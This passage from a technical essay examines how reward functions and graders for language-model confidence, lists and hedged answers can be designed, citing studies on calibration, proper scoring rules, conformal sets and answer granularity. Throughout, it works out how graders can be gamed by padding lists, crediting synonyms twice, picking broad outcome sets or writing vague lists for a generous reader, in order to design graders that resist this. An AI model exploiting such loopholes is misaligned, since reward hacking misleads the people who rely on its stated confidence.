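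One test of this method used QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have many right answers. Before training, about a quarter of the model's answers were right and its calibration error was 0.53. Training cut the error to 0.08 (0.11 in another comparison in the paper) and left accuracy about the same. Training only on questions with one answer also reduced the error on lists, to 0.18. The method makes the model's probabilities more trustworthy, but it can't teach the model to include a likely answer that it would otherwise leave out.

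Puri and colleagues train the answers and the numbers together. The prompt sets the number of answers, K, which was three in the main experiments. If cᵢ is 1 when answer i is right and 0 when it is wrong, the reward is

Σcᵢ − (1/K) Σ(qᵢ − cᵢ)².

The model gets no reward at all if two answers in its list are identical. On questions with only one right answer, it loses the reward for correct formatting if its confidences add up to more than 1.

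The first term counts the right answers and ignores the confidences, so it is a mention-counting reward. In the machine example, its expected value is the total probability of the parts named. Only the second term gives the model an incentive to state honest probabilities. The answer "pump 0.60, valve 0.25, sensor 0.10" has an expected reward of 0.95 − 0.1725 = 0.7775. If the model gives each part one third instead, the first term stays at 0.95 and the total falls only to 0.733.

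This is fairly harmless while K is fixed. An answer with probability p adds p − p(1 − p)/K to the expected reward. This amount rises with p, so the model should name its K most probable answers and report the probability it believes each one has. A model that is certain the answer is the pump still has to name two other parts, but it can give them a confidence of 0.

If the model could choose K, the reward would favor long lists, because each additional plausible answer raises the count and each additional answer of any kind lowers the average error if its confidence is accurate. For example, an impossible cause listed at 0% has no error, so including it lowers the average. The table compares the expected reward with what it would be if the grader added up the squared errors instead of averaging them, assuming the model reports its confidences honestly.

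| Answers listed | Right answers expected | Reward with average error | Reward with total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 0.60 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Pump, valve | 0.85 | 0.636 | 0.423 |
| Pump, valve, sensor | 0.95 | 0.778 | 0.433 |
| All four causes | 1.00 | 0.859 | 0.435 |
| All four, plus 6 impossible causes at 0% | 1.00 | 0.944 | 0.435 |
| All four, plus 96 impossible causes at 0% | 1.00 | 0.994 | 0.435 |

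With a hundred answers, the reward is almost purely a count of mentions. The stated confidences hardly affect it, because the penalty for misstating each one is divided by a hundred.

Adding up the errors removes both incentives. Because each cᵢ is either 0 or 1, cᵢ − (qᵢ − cᵢ)² equals 2qᵢcᵢ − qᵢ². When one answer on the list is right, these terms sum to 2q − Σqᵢ², where q is the probability given to that answer. This is the full Brier score. The model could then choose the length of its own list, since a plausible answer would add p² to the expected score and an impossible one would add nothing.

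Averaging still has some merit. With K = 3, an answer adds ⅔p + ⅓p² to the expected reward, so an unlikely but correct answer still adds a good deal to the reward. Chandak and colleagues added a second point for correctness to get the same effect. The three-answer reward was also partly meant to get more correct answers into each set, which makes sense for cases that have several correct answers.

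A grader that lets the model name its own answers must also detect when two names mean the same thing. Suppose the model lists "the pump" and "the pump assembly" at 60% each, and a lenient judge accepts both. Under the total-error formula, the expected reward doubles from 0.36 to 0.72, even though the second answer adds no information. Checking the list for identically worded answers wouldn't catch this. In the diagnosis experiments, the grader accepted only exact matches with the reference names, so it would have given no credit for an added synonym, but also none for a correct diagnosis worded slightly differently.

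### What happened with three answers

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on diagnosis cases from DDXPlus, a medical dataset in which several conditions can count as correct for one patient. They also trained it on HotpotQA questions that each had a single right answer, with one or both of the necessary paragraphs missing. To get three answers from the models trained to give one, they sampled those models three times.

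| Training | Right answers per set | Top-answer accuracy | Top-answer calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis** | | | |
| One answer | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| One answer with confidence | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Three answers | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Three answers with confidences | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| **Missing evidence** | | | |
| One answer | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| One answer with confidence | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
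| Three answers | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Three answers with confidences | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

On diagnosis, training models to give three answers put more correct conditions in each set but lowered the accuracy of the top answer, from 0.50 to 0.42 without confidences and from 0.55 to 0.43 with them. The longer list may be worth that loss to a doctor who wants conditions to test for, but it is worse for someone who will act only on the top answer.

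Part of the drop probably comes from asking for three answers. When the researchers prompted the ordinary one-answer model for three, without extra training, its top-answer accuracy was also 0.42. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers either, so the model isn't directly trained to put the best one first. On programming tasks, however, where a set can contain several working solutions, training on three answers raised top-answer accuracy from 0.29 to 0.49 without confidences and from 0.27 to 0.48 with them.

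The confidences on diagnosis were very well calibrated, with an error of 0.01 for the top answer. The researchers also used the confidences in each set to calculate the probability that it contained at least one right answer. Those probabilities had an error of 0.02, compared with 0.13 for the model trained on three answers without regard to confidence. Good calibration didn't make up for the weaker first answer, because it means only that a top diagnosis with a confidence of 40% was right about 40% of the time.

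Calibration was poor on the questions with missing evidence, which are closer to the broken machine because only one answer can be right. The top answer's calibration error was 0.31, more than twice the 0.13 of the model trained to give one answer with a confidence. The right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time, so calibrated confidences should usually have added up to much less than 1. Puri and colleagues found that the model strongly tended to make them add up to 1, even after reinforcement learning.

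Averaging the reward over three answers may have made this habit harder to break. If the model overstates the probability of its top answer by 0.20, the one-answer reward falls by 0.04 on average, but the three-answer reward falls by only 0.013. The penalty for probabilities that sum to more than 1 doesn't help, because the habit produces sums of exactly 1.

The three-answer format did at least use fewer tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). On diagnosis, one set of three answers with confidences took 510 tokens, while three separate samples from the one-answer model took 1,378.

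### A fixed list of outcomes

Grading is simpler when a question comes with a list of possible outcomes. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,568 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Each question has a finite list of mutually exclusive outcomes. The model searches an archive of news published up to a given date, then reports a probability distribution over the outcomes. The grader matches the outcome labels exactly and calculates the Brier loss over the whole distribution.

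If the grader can't use a forecast, it substitutes equal probabilities for all K outcomes, which gives a loss of 1 − 1/K. A well-calibrated model can't lower its expected loss by submitting an unusable forecast, since reporting its actual probabilities never has a higher expected loss than equal probabilities. The substitution would help an overconfident model, though. Equal probabilities had an average loss of 0.771 on the 230 test questions, and four of the twelve models did worse without access to news. The worst, gpt-oss-120b, had a loss of 0.896.

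Access to the archive improved all twelve models. When models kept no notes between dates, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest loss of any model, 0.554, though the market's own probabilities had a lower loss of 0.498. GPT-5.5 picked the right outcome slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol (57.7% of the time against 56.4%) but had a higher loss of 0.564. A grader that scored only the most probable outcome would have ranked GPT-5.5 above GPT-5.6 Sol.

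The training experiment in *Forecast-Dojo* trained a smaller model to imitate the research and forecasts of a larger one, without using the Brier loss as a reward. This lowered the smaller model's Brier loss from 0.924 to 0.749 and raised its accuracy from 34.8% to 42.8%, but it was still only slightly better than spreading probability evenly across the answers.

### Which proper rule to train with

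In theory, every strictly proper rule leads to the same honest report, but training moves a model only part of the way there. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of rule matters in practice. They trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, once with each of five strictly proper rules and with all other settings the same. They then tested the resulting models on 965 new questions.

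Three of the rules were the log, Brier and spherical scores. The other two came from the beta family, which gives different weights to different decision thresholds. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on probabilities near 50%.

| Rule used in training | Calibration error | Brier loss | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | **0.043** | 0.1653 | **−0.513** |
| Brier | 0.057 | **0.1648** | −0.519 |
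| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.1680 | −0.527 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.1677 | −0.522 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.1731 | −0.554 |
| No training | 0.110 | 0.1861 | −0.559 |

All five improved on the untrained model. The log and Brier scores each did best on their own measure, but the gaps between them are small. The main comparison also used only one training run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds, they found that small differences in overall performance depended on the seed. The difference between 0.043 and 0.057 is therefore weak evidence that training with the log score gives better calibration.

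Beta(8,8) did noticeably worse, plausibly because it hardly distinguishes between good and bad probabilities well below 50%. Many good forecasts lie in that range, since only 28.5% of the test events happened. The rules also all used the same training settings, and some might have done better with settings chosen for them.

The training algorithm can also undo the effect of a proper scoring rule. The usual version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a claim has a 60% chance of being true, and the model writes two forecasts, 0.60 and 0.90. The 0.90 forecast has the better Brier score by 0.15 if the claim is true, and the 0.60 forecast has the better score by 0.45 if it is false, so the honest forecast of 0.60 scores better on average.

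After the division, however, the better of the two forecasts always gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, no matter how large the gap. The forecast of 0.90 now averages 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20, so training makes the model overconfident even though the scoring rule is proper. Turtel and colleagues leave out the division to preserve the rule's incentives. Puri and colleagues also leave it out, as do Chandak and colleagues, both mainly to keep training stable.

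## Hard cases: when is naming several options honest?

The broken machine is a convenient example because exactly one part failed, the model had useful evidence, and everyone agreed on the four options beforehand. Many real questions lack one of these features, and for some of them the right answer is a list or equal probabilities for each option.

### One outcome cannot refute "60% pump" either

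Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a pump fault, and the repairer finds a broken valve instead. Someone defending the forecast can point out that it left a 40% chance of a fault elsewhere. The list "the pump, the valve or the sensor" is just as easy to defend, so it is fair to ask why the forecast is any more testable.

A broken valve gives the forecast a much higher Brier loss than a broken pump would, whereas a grader that counts mentions gives the list full marks either way. One bad score is weak evidence against a forecaster, but the evidence accumulates over many forecasts. Suppose the model assigns a 60% probability to a pump fault in each of many unrelated machines, and the pump is at fault in only 30% of them. A rival that assigns 30% to the same machines gets a better log score by 0.18 per machine on average. The exponential of the total gap is how many times more probable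 the actual results were under the rival's forecasts. The expected gap is 4.6 after 25 machines, which corresponds to a factor of about 100, and 18.4 after 100 machines, which corresponds to a factor of nearly 100 million.

Repair records can't strictly disprove a 60% forecast, since any run of repairs is possible at 60%, but they can provide evidence against it. A list without probabilities is much harder to test. If the list contains the broken part on 95 machines out of 100, a grader learns that it is usually right. That figure would be the same whether the pump caused 80 of those failures or two, and neither frequency would count against the list, because it assigns the pump no probability.

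The test is slow when errors are small, though. If the pump is at fault in 55% of machines and the model gives that a probability of 60%, it takes about 900 machines to reach odds of 100 to 1. The test can also miss large errors that cancel out. Suppose half the machines are old and half are new, and the pump is at fault in 90% of the old ones and 30% of the new ones. If the model gives 60% for every machine, its forecasts match the overall rate exactly, but each one is off by 30 points.

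### Always stating the base rate

That model is perfectly calibrated, but the repairer could get the same number from the workshop's records. Calibration is therefore not enough, and there is a standard way to measure what it misses. Murphy's paper *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) splits the Brier loss into three terms. For a yes-or-no claim such as "the pump failed", group the forecasts by their stated probability f. Let o be the share of claims in a group that came true and ō the share that came true overall. Then

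Brier loss = average of (f − o)² − average of (o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The first term is called reliability. It is the calibration error, so lower is better. The second is resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes, and it reduces the loss. The third is uncertainty, which depends only on the questions. Here are four forecasters on the old and new machines:

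| Forecast for old and new machines | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% and 30% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 30% and 90% | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

The forecaster who always says 60% ties for the best calibration. The overconfident forecaster in the third row is badly calibrated but has a lower Brier loss than the one who always says 60%, because its forecasts distinguish old machines from new ones. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that the uncertainty term equals the loss of a forecaster who always states the base rate. Another forecaster therefore beats that forecaster only if its resolution term is larger than its reliability term.

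The last row has the same resolution as the two above it, despite being such a bad forecast, because resolution measures only whether the forecasts sort the machines into different groups. A forecaster who consistently gets the groups backwards still separates them, and anyone who spotted the pattern could correct the forecasts by swapping the two numbers. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert make the general point that statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution.

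*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to proper scores in general, including the log score. How forecasters rank still depends on which score is used. Under the log score, the forecaster who says 100% and 0% has an infinite reliability term and ranks below the one who always says 60%.

In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) found a real model that behaves much like the base-rate forecaster. The study tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and the Arabic-focused Jais-adapted-7B, on multiple-choice medical exams, and both were overconfident. Mariya then applied temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's option scores by one number, fitted on separate questions, to make its forecasts less extreme. For Jais on Arabic questions, this cut the calibration error from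 0.308 to 0.042. But Jais was right only 31% of the time, and after scaling its confidence was close to that figure for almost every question. It scored only 0.58 on a measure of how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

After scaling, Qwen on English questions had the largest calibration error of the four combinations (0.068), but its confidence was the most useful, scoring 0.73 on the ranking measure. When it answered only the 20% of questions on which it was most confident, its error rate fell from 44% to 10%.

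The base-rate forecaster may be reporting all there is to know. Resolution also depends heavily on which questions are in the test. In the table, a forecaster who knows only each machine's age has a resolution of 0.09, but the same forecaster would have a resolution of zero on a test of old machines only. So models should answer the same questions, and the comparison should include a forecaster who knows only the obvious facts, such as age.

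Small groups also distort measured resolution and reliability. If a forecaster divides 100 of these machines at random into ten groups of ten, chance alone produces a measured resolution of about 0.02. Measured reliability rises by a similar amount, and the two errors roughly cancel in the total loss, so the total is more trustworthy than either part.

### When the evidence is evenly balanced

When nothing in the maintenance log favours any of the four parts, the honest report is 25% for each. A model that splits its probability evenly among the options on every question would report the same numbers, so this answer alone can't show which kind of model gave it.

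The difference appears once the test includes machines with good evidence. Suppose that on half the machines the log points clearly to one part, with a probability of 0.85, and the other three have 0.05 each. On the other half the evidence is balanced. The expected Brier losses are:

| Model | Clear evidence | Balanced evidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports what the evidence supports | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
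| Always spreads evenly | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always certain of one part | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.90 |

A good test measures how much a model's answer changes with the evidence, by asking about the same machines once with the log and once without it. The model in the first row narrows its distribution when it gets the log, and its loss falls from 0.75 to 0.27. The model that always spreads evenly gives the same distribution both times. Damani and colleagues' questions with paragraphs removed would suit this kind of test.

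Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, ran a comparison of this kind with vague answers instead of probabilities. They trained four models to give a less detailed answer when unsure, such as "1879" instead of a full date of birth. The training examples came from each model's own samples: if at least 16 of 20 sampled answers agreed on the year but not the day, the model learned to state the year.

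Their test compared training with a fixed cap, which reduces all of the original model's more detailed answers to one level of detail, chosen afterwards to give the best result. On dates, the cap produced the most correct answers for every model. The smallest model, LFM2.5-1.2B, was right 87% of the time when capped at the century, compared with 56% after training. Choosing by accuracy alone would therefore favor the model that is vague about everything.

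Ellinger and Groh also used a score that gives more credit for more detail and subtracts a point for a wrong answer. On dates, Ministral 3 3B scored 0.30 with training and 0.15 with the cap. The gap for Qwen3.5-9B was smaller and could be due to chance, and LFM2.5-1.2B scored the same with either method. Gemma 4 31B, the largest model, did worse with training, scoring 0.16 compared with 0.30 with the cap.

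They then checked whether the vagueness tracked uncertainty. On three other sets of questions, all four trained models became less detailed more often where the original model's confidence had been low. For Qwen on one dataset, the odds of a less detailed answer were 11 times as high at low confidence as at high confidence, but for LFM on SimpleQA they were only 1.3 times as high. An effect that small is hard to distinguish in practice from being vague regardless of confidence.

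The scores don't show why a model spreads its probability evenly. It might be unable to read the log, or it might have learned that spreading is safe. Both cases get the same score, and arguably should, since the repairer is equally badly off. To tell them apart, one can ask the model to name a single part. On the machines with clear evidence, a model that can't read the log will be right about 25% of the time, while one that is right 85% of the time had information that its probabilities didn't reflect.

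### When several answers are correct

A question about the symptoms of a disease calls for a list, and the probabilities of the listed symptoms need not sum to 1. Suppose a model gives pain a 95% chance of being a recognised symptom, fever 90%, nausea 60% and a rash 5%. These add up to 2.5, which is the expected number of correct symptoms among the four by the model's own probabilities.

The grader can treat each item as its own yes-or-no claim. Under the score from the previous section, an item stated with probability q earns 2q − q² if it is correct and −q² if it is not, and an item left out earns 0. The grader can also score a plain list by treating each listed item as a claim stated with 100% probability.

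| Symptom | Probability | Listed plainly | Listed with its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fever | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Nausea | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Rash | 0.05 | −0.90 | 0.0025 |

A plain list of the first three symptoms has an expected score of 1.90, not far below the 2.08 for all four with probabilities. Adding the rash to the plain list lowers its expected score to 1.00, whereas a mention-counting grader would have rewarded the addition. So a plain list is a reasonable answer to this kind of question if every item on it is more likely right than wrong. Forcing the four probabilities to sum to 1 would turn the 95% for pain into 38% and lower the expected score from 2.08 to 1.33.

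Methods that assume a single right answer make a similar mistake. A common way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking for an over-the-counter headache drug. In 20 samples, a model names acetaminophen 6 times and ibuprofen 12 times. Both are correct, so 90% of its answers are right, but the estimated confidence in acetaminophen is only 0.3.

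Wang and colleagues built 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers, each asking for just one of them. As the number of right answers went from one to six, the accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-70B rose from 48% to 62%, while its confidence, measured by agreement among its samples, fell from 51% to 36%. The drop was nearly three times as large as for the 8B version, plausibly because the larger model has learned more of the right answers and alternates between them. A model's samples can therefore be evenly spread when it has learned several right answers, as well as when it has learned none.

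Scoring items separately has a cost, because it ignores how they are related. Suppose a model gives each of two diagnoses a 50% chance. The chance that at least one is right is 100% if exactly one of them must be true, 75% if they are independent, and 50% if they always occur together. Separate scores can't distinguish these. Puri and colleagues add the confidences when only one answer can be right, and otherwise use

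1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃),

which assumes independence. Someone also has to know which kind of question it is, and a patient's pain may have one cause or two. Separate Brier scores are the safer choice when nobody knows, since they reward honest probabilities in both cases.

A different approach keeps the bare list but attaches a success rate to it. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for building lists that contain the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Mariya's version works as follows:

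1. Take a set of calibration questions with known answers, and record the probability the model gave to each right answer.
2. Find the cutoff that about 90% of those probabilities reach.
3. For a new question, list every option whose probability is at least the cutoff.

If the new questions resemble the calibration questions, at least 90% of the lists will contain the right answer on average. For the broken machine, a cutoff of 0.10 would produce the list "the pump, the valve or the sensor". A mention-counting grader that deducted 0.10 for each name would lead to the same list, but here the cutoff comes from the calibration data.

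This makes the list more honest than a bare one, because anyone can check the stated rate. But a method can reach a 90% rate while ignoring the question, by listing every option nine times in ten and nothing the tenth time. Researchers therefore judge these lists by their size, and they can be large. In all 24 of Mariya's settings, the lists contained the truth at very nearly the target rate. With a 90% target, they included 63% of the options for Qwen in English and 89% for Jais in Arabic, and two thirds of the Jais lists included every option. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports lists of possible next words or word fragments that contained the right one 91.2% of the time but had 847 entries on average.

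*Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) found that better models need smaller lists to contain the truth at the same rate, so at a fixed rate, list size is a usable measure of how much a model knows. But the guaranteed rate is an average over all questions, so the lists could contain the truth 99% of the time on easy questions and much less often on hard ones. The lists also don't show the repairer that the pump is six times as likely as the sensor.

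Open-ended questions add another difficulty because the list can include only answers the model has produced. If the right answer is among the model's samples on 80% of questions, lists drawn from those samples can contain it on at most 80% of questions. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) proves an upper bound of this kind, and *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) offers a guarantee only when the user accepts an error rate above a certain minimum.

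### When one broad answer hides a list

"A mechanical fault" names only one thing, but it is true if either the pump or the valve failed, so it has an 85% chance of being right. Suppose the grader accepts "a mechanical fault, 85%" when the valve turns out to be broken. Under the answer-plus-confidence reward, an answer with honestly stated confidence p has an expected reward of p². On average, "the pump, 60%" scores 0.36, "a mechanical fault, 85%" scores 0.72, and "one of the parts failed, 100%" scores 1.

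The scoring rule has not malfunctioned. For each of these answers, the model still does best by stating its honest confidence. But a scoring rule is proper only for a fixed outcome set, and here the model has chosen its own. The same thing happens with whole distributions, even when every report is honest:

| Options the model reports on | Brier loss | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Pump, valve, sensor, wiring | 0.565 | −1.03 |
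| Pump, something else | 0.48 | −0.67 |
| Mechanical fault, electrical fault | 0.255 | −0.42 |
| One of the parts failed | 0 | 0 |

Merging options never worsens an honest forecaster's expected score, so a model that can choose its options will choose broad ones. This has the same problem as mention-counting, because a general term can cover many possible answers just as a list does.

Calibration depends on the options in the same way. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines it only relative to a function that sorts a model's possible answers into classes. "Paris" and "It's Paris" might go into one class and "Rome" into another, and the model's confidence in a class is the total probability of the answers in it. The paper points out that a model can be calibrated under one sorting but not another. For example, a model that swapped its probabilities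 for the pump and the valve would still give mechanical faults a total of 85%. It would be well calibrated for someone deciding whether to call a mechanic or an electrician, but badly calibrated for someone ordering parts.

Synonyms can earn credit twice, as "the pump assembly" did. Overlapping options cause a similar problem. If the seal is part of the pump, "the pump" and "a worn seal" can both be true, and a grader who expects exactly one right answer has to pick between them.

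"Something else" is harder to handle because an option like it is often necessary. It is harmless if the grader defines it in advance, like Breese and Heckerman's "all other" fault, and every model has to use the same definition. If it means "whatever this answer didn't name", a model can expand it by naming fewer options. In the table, the model that named only the pump and gave "something else" 40% got a better score than the one that named all four parts. Giving no credit for the unnamed remainder, as Chandak and colleagues do, removes the incentive to name fewer options.

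*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) takes the stricter approach. It starts with a declared list of states, such as "urgent" and "routine", and maps each phrase the model might produce to one of them. Ambiguous and irrelevant phrases go into a separate class, so they can't count towards any of the declared states.

A grader can also score the broad answer on the original four parts. Suppose it splits the 85% for "a mechanical fault" equally between the pump and the valve, and the remaining 15% equally between the sensor and the wiring. One minus the Brier loss is then 0.3725 on average, slightly better than the 0.36 for "the pump, 60%" and worse than the 0.435 for the full distribution. This ranking seems right, because the broad answer gives some information but leaves out which mechanical part is more likely.

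This works only if the grader can list the most specific options, which is impractical for most factual questions. The grader can instead accept broad answers but give them less credit. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) applies an early version of this to 12,452 questions. Each question has a series of correct answers from specific to broad, such as Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England for a place of birth. The most specific answer earns 1 point, and each step broader multiplies the credit by e^(−λ), where the grader chooses λ. Wrong answers and "I don't know" both earn 0.

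A method called DRAG samples several answers and returns the most specific statement consistent with them. If the samples are three different dates in 1958, DRAG answers "1958". In tests, telling the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain cut its errors from 42% to 31% but left 17% of the questions unanswered. DRAG left only 6% unanswered, and the share of correct but broad answers rose from about 5% to 16%.

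The choice of λ determines which answer earns more expected credit. Answering "the pump" has an expected credit of 0.60. If "a mechanical fault" is one step broader, its expected credit is 0.63 at λ = 0.3 but only 0.31 at λ = 1. The number of steps is a crude measure of content, since going from a town to its county may give up far less information than going from a county to its country. Yona and colleagues also raise the concern that broad answers are easier to guess. For example, a model could answer "Russia" because a person's name sounds Russian.

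Ellinger and Groh replace the count of steps with a measure of how much uncertainty the answer removes. If an answer narrows N possibilities down to n, a correct one earns

log(N/n) / log(N/n*),

where n* is the number left by the most specific answer. For dates they start from a 1,000-year period, so a correct century earns 0.18, a decade 0.36, a year 0.54 and an exact day 1. A wrong answer loses 1 point at any level of detail. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right about the day, 90% about the year and 99% about the century. Its expected scores are −0.20, 0.39 and 0.17, so it should state the year.

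For the broken machine, the formula gives "a mechanical fault" 0.5 when correct, because it cuts four possibilities to two. Its expected score is 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.275, compared with 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 for "the pump", so the broad answer is better here. "One of the parts failed" scores zero. If the pump's probability rose to 0.75, "the pump" would have an expected score of 0.50, and the model should be specific.

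When Ellinger and Groh set the penalty for errors to 0, their training lowered all four models' scores on questions about places. With the penalty, three of the four had improved. They also did not score "either A or B" answers if the alternatives conflict, even when such an answer conveys something useful.

Another test shows what happens when scoring penalizes broad answers too little. It replaced the formula with a simple ranking in which a correct answer beats no answer, no answer beats a wrong one, and detail matters only if both answers are correct. Under this ranking, stock phrases such as "the book was written by an author" won more often than they lost against every model, trained or not. They beat the trained Qwen model on 48% of questions and lost to it on 33%.

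Later methods apply the idea to whole texts. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, split an answer into separate claims and replace each uncertain one with a broader version that the model is more confident in. The fewer people or things a claim could describe, the more informative they count it. By their count, Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, on a scale where 0 fits everyone and 1 fits a single person. On biographies, broadening uncertain claims gave a better trade-off between errors and retained information than deleting them, lowering a summary measure of the error rate across levels of retained information by 21% on average over five models.

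*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) treats a broad claim as a set of possible answers. The method samples many answers, starts with the most common one and adds others until the set is large enough to meet a target error rate on calibration data. A language model then writes a claim that covers the set. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more common, because a set of neighbouring years is much easier to describe. Ordinary language has short names for only some sets. "A mechanical fault" covers the pump and the valve, but no everyday phrase covers just the pump and the sensor, so a model restricted to broad phrases may have to include a part to which it assigns a low probability or omit one to which it assigns a high probability.

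Jiang and colleagues report that a small model trained this way was more accurate than GPT-4o on a hard set of factual questions. But their accuracy measure deliberately does not penalize general claims, so the result shows that the model's broader claims are true more often, not that it has more factual knowledge.

Fixing the outcome set in advance doesn't settle which set to use. The machine's four parts can be divided further, since the pump has a seal, a bearing and a motor. A grader who scored these separately would penalize a model for uncertainty that makes no difference to a repairer who replaces whole pumps. If the reader only has to choose between a mechanic and an electrician, "a mechanical fault, 85%" is a complete answer. The grader should therefore choose the options based on what the reader has to decide, before seeing the model's answer.

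## Reading probabilities out of long hedged prose

The log and Brier scores need numbers, but repair reports and medical notes usually express doubt in words, often scattered over several paragraphs. A grader has to turn these words into probabilities before it can score the text. A model trained on the score learns from this conversion as well as from the scoring rule, so a careless conversion can again reward the model for listing every possible answer.

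### From a sentence to a score

Suppose a report on the broken machine contains the sentence "It was probably the pump, though the valve or the sensor cannot be excluded." A grader can convert and score it in six steps:

1. Choose the question, here "Which part failed?", before seeing the report.
2. Extract the options that the text offers as possible answers: the pump, the valve and the sensor.
3. Give each of them a probability.
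4. Settle what the unmentioned options get, here the wiring.
5. Match the options to the true answer, for example by deciding whether "the feed pump" counts as "the pump".
6. Apply the scoring rule.

The third step leaves the most room for disagreement. If the pump failed, a reader who takes "probably" to mean 70% and splits the rest evenly gives the sentence a log score of −0.36, while a reader who assigns a third to each of the three named parts gives it −1.10. The last column of the table shows the average score for a writer who believes the probabilities are 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15.

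| Reading of the sentence | Pump failed | Valve failed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | −0.36 | −1.90 | −0.82 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.11 | −3.00 | −0.97 |
| One third each | −1.10 | −1.10 | −1.10 |

The writer scores highest on average with the reader who recovers the intended numbers. The other two readers lower an honest writer's score, but the writer can avoid most of this loss by writing "70%" instead of "probably".

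The grader also has to choose a probability for the wiring. If the grader gives it zero and the wiring turns out to be the cause, the log score is minus infinity, while the Brier loss is 1.535. If the grader gives it 5% and scales the other three probabilities down so that all four sum to 100%, the log score is −3.00 when the wiring failed, and the score when the pump failed drops only from −0.36 to −0.41.

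A grader can also misread a sentence during extraction, for example by counting the wiring as a possible answer because "We tested the wiring and found it sound" mentions it.

### What a generous reader would teach

The reward for a model trained this way depends on the probabilities the reader extracts from its prose. If the reader assigns probabilities that score well to lists of answers that don't say how likely each one is, the model will learn to write such lists.

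If a reader gives every part in such a list a probability of 0.50, "the pump, the valve, the sensor or the wiring" gets a log score of −0.69 whichever part failed. The honest distribution averages −1.03, so the model scores better by leaving out how likely each part is. On this machine, the list scores better whenever the reader gives each named part more than about 0.36. Either repair described earlier, penalizing totals other than 1 or dividing the numbers by their total, removes this advantage.

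Neither repair works if the reader already knows a lot about the subject. Suppose the reader has seen the symptoms, and whenever a list includes the true cause, it gives that cause 0.80 and divides the rest among the others. The probabilities sum to 1, yet the list of all four parts scores −0.22, so the model is rewarded for a diagnosis the reader made. To prevent this, the grader has to make the reader rely on the text alone. One check is to replace the part names with neutral labels. If the reader's probabilities for a bare list change, it was using its own knowledge.

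The scoring rule is proper only for the probabilities the reader assigns to the words, not for the words themselves. If the reader takes "possible" to mean 25%, the model gets its best expected score by writing "possible" whenever its own probability is 25%. People who take the word to mean something else will still be misled.

### A reader model in the training loop

Band and colleagues built a training method around such a reader. By their account, it was the first to produce long texts that make many claims and state calibrated confidence in words. They call a model linguistically calibrated if a given reader can make calibrated forecasts from its text. This definition concerns only the reader's forecasts, so it doesn't require defining a paragraph's confidence.

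They worked with Llama 2 7B, a small open model that almost never expressed doubt in its paragraphs, so they first had to teach it how. They sampled several paragraphs on the same topic from the model and had a larger model merge them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the samples named one band and 5% another, the merged paragraph would express roughly those confidences. They then trained the small model to imitate the merged paragraphs.

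Reinforcement learning came next:

1. Take a trivia question with a known answer, such as which book has a boy hiding in an apple barrel on a ship, and turn it into a request for a paragraph on the subject that doesn't give the answer away.
2. Let the model write the paragraph.
3. Have one small model extract every possible answer to the original question from the paragraph.
4. Have a second model give each extracted answer a probability based on the paragraph. Answers that the paragraph does not offer get 0.
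5. Reward the writer with the log of the probability given to the right answer, minus the penalty for totals other than 1.

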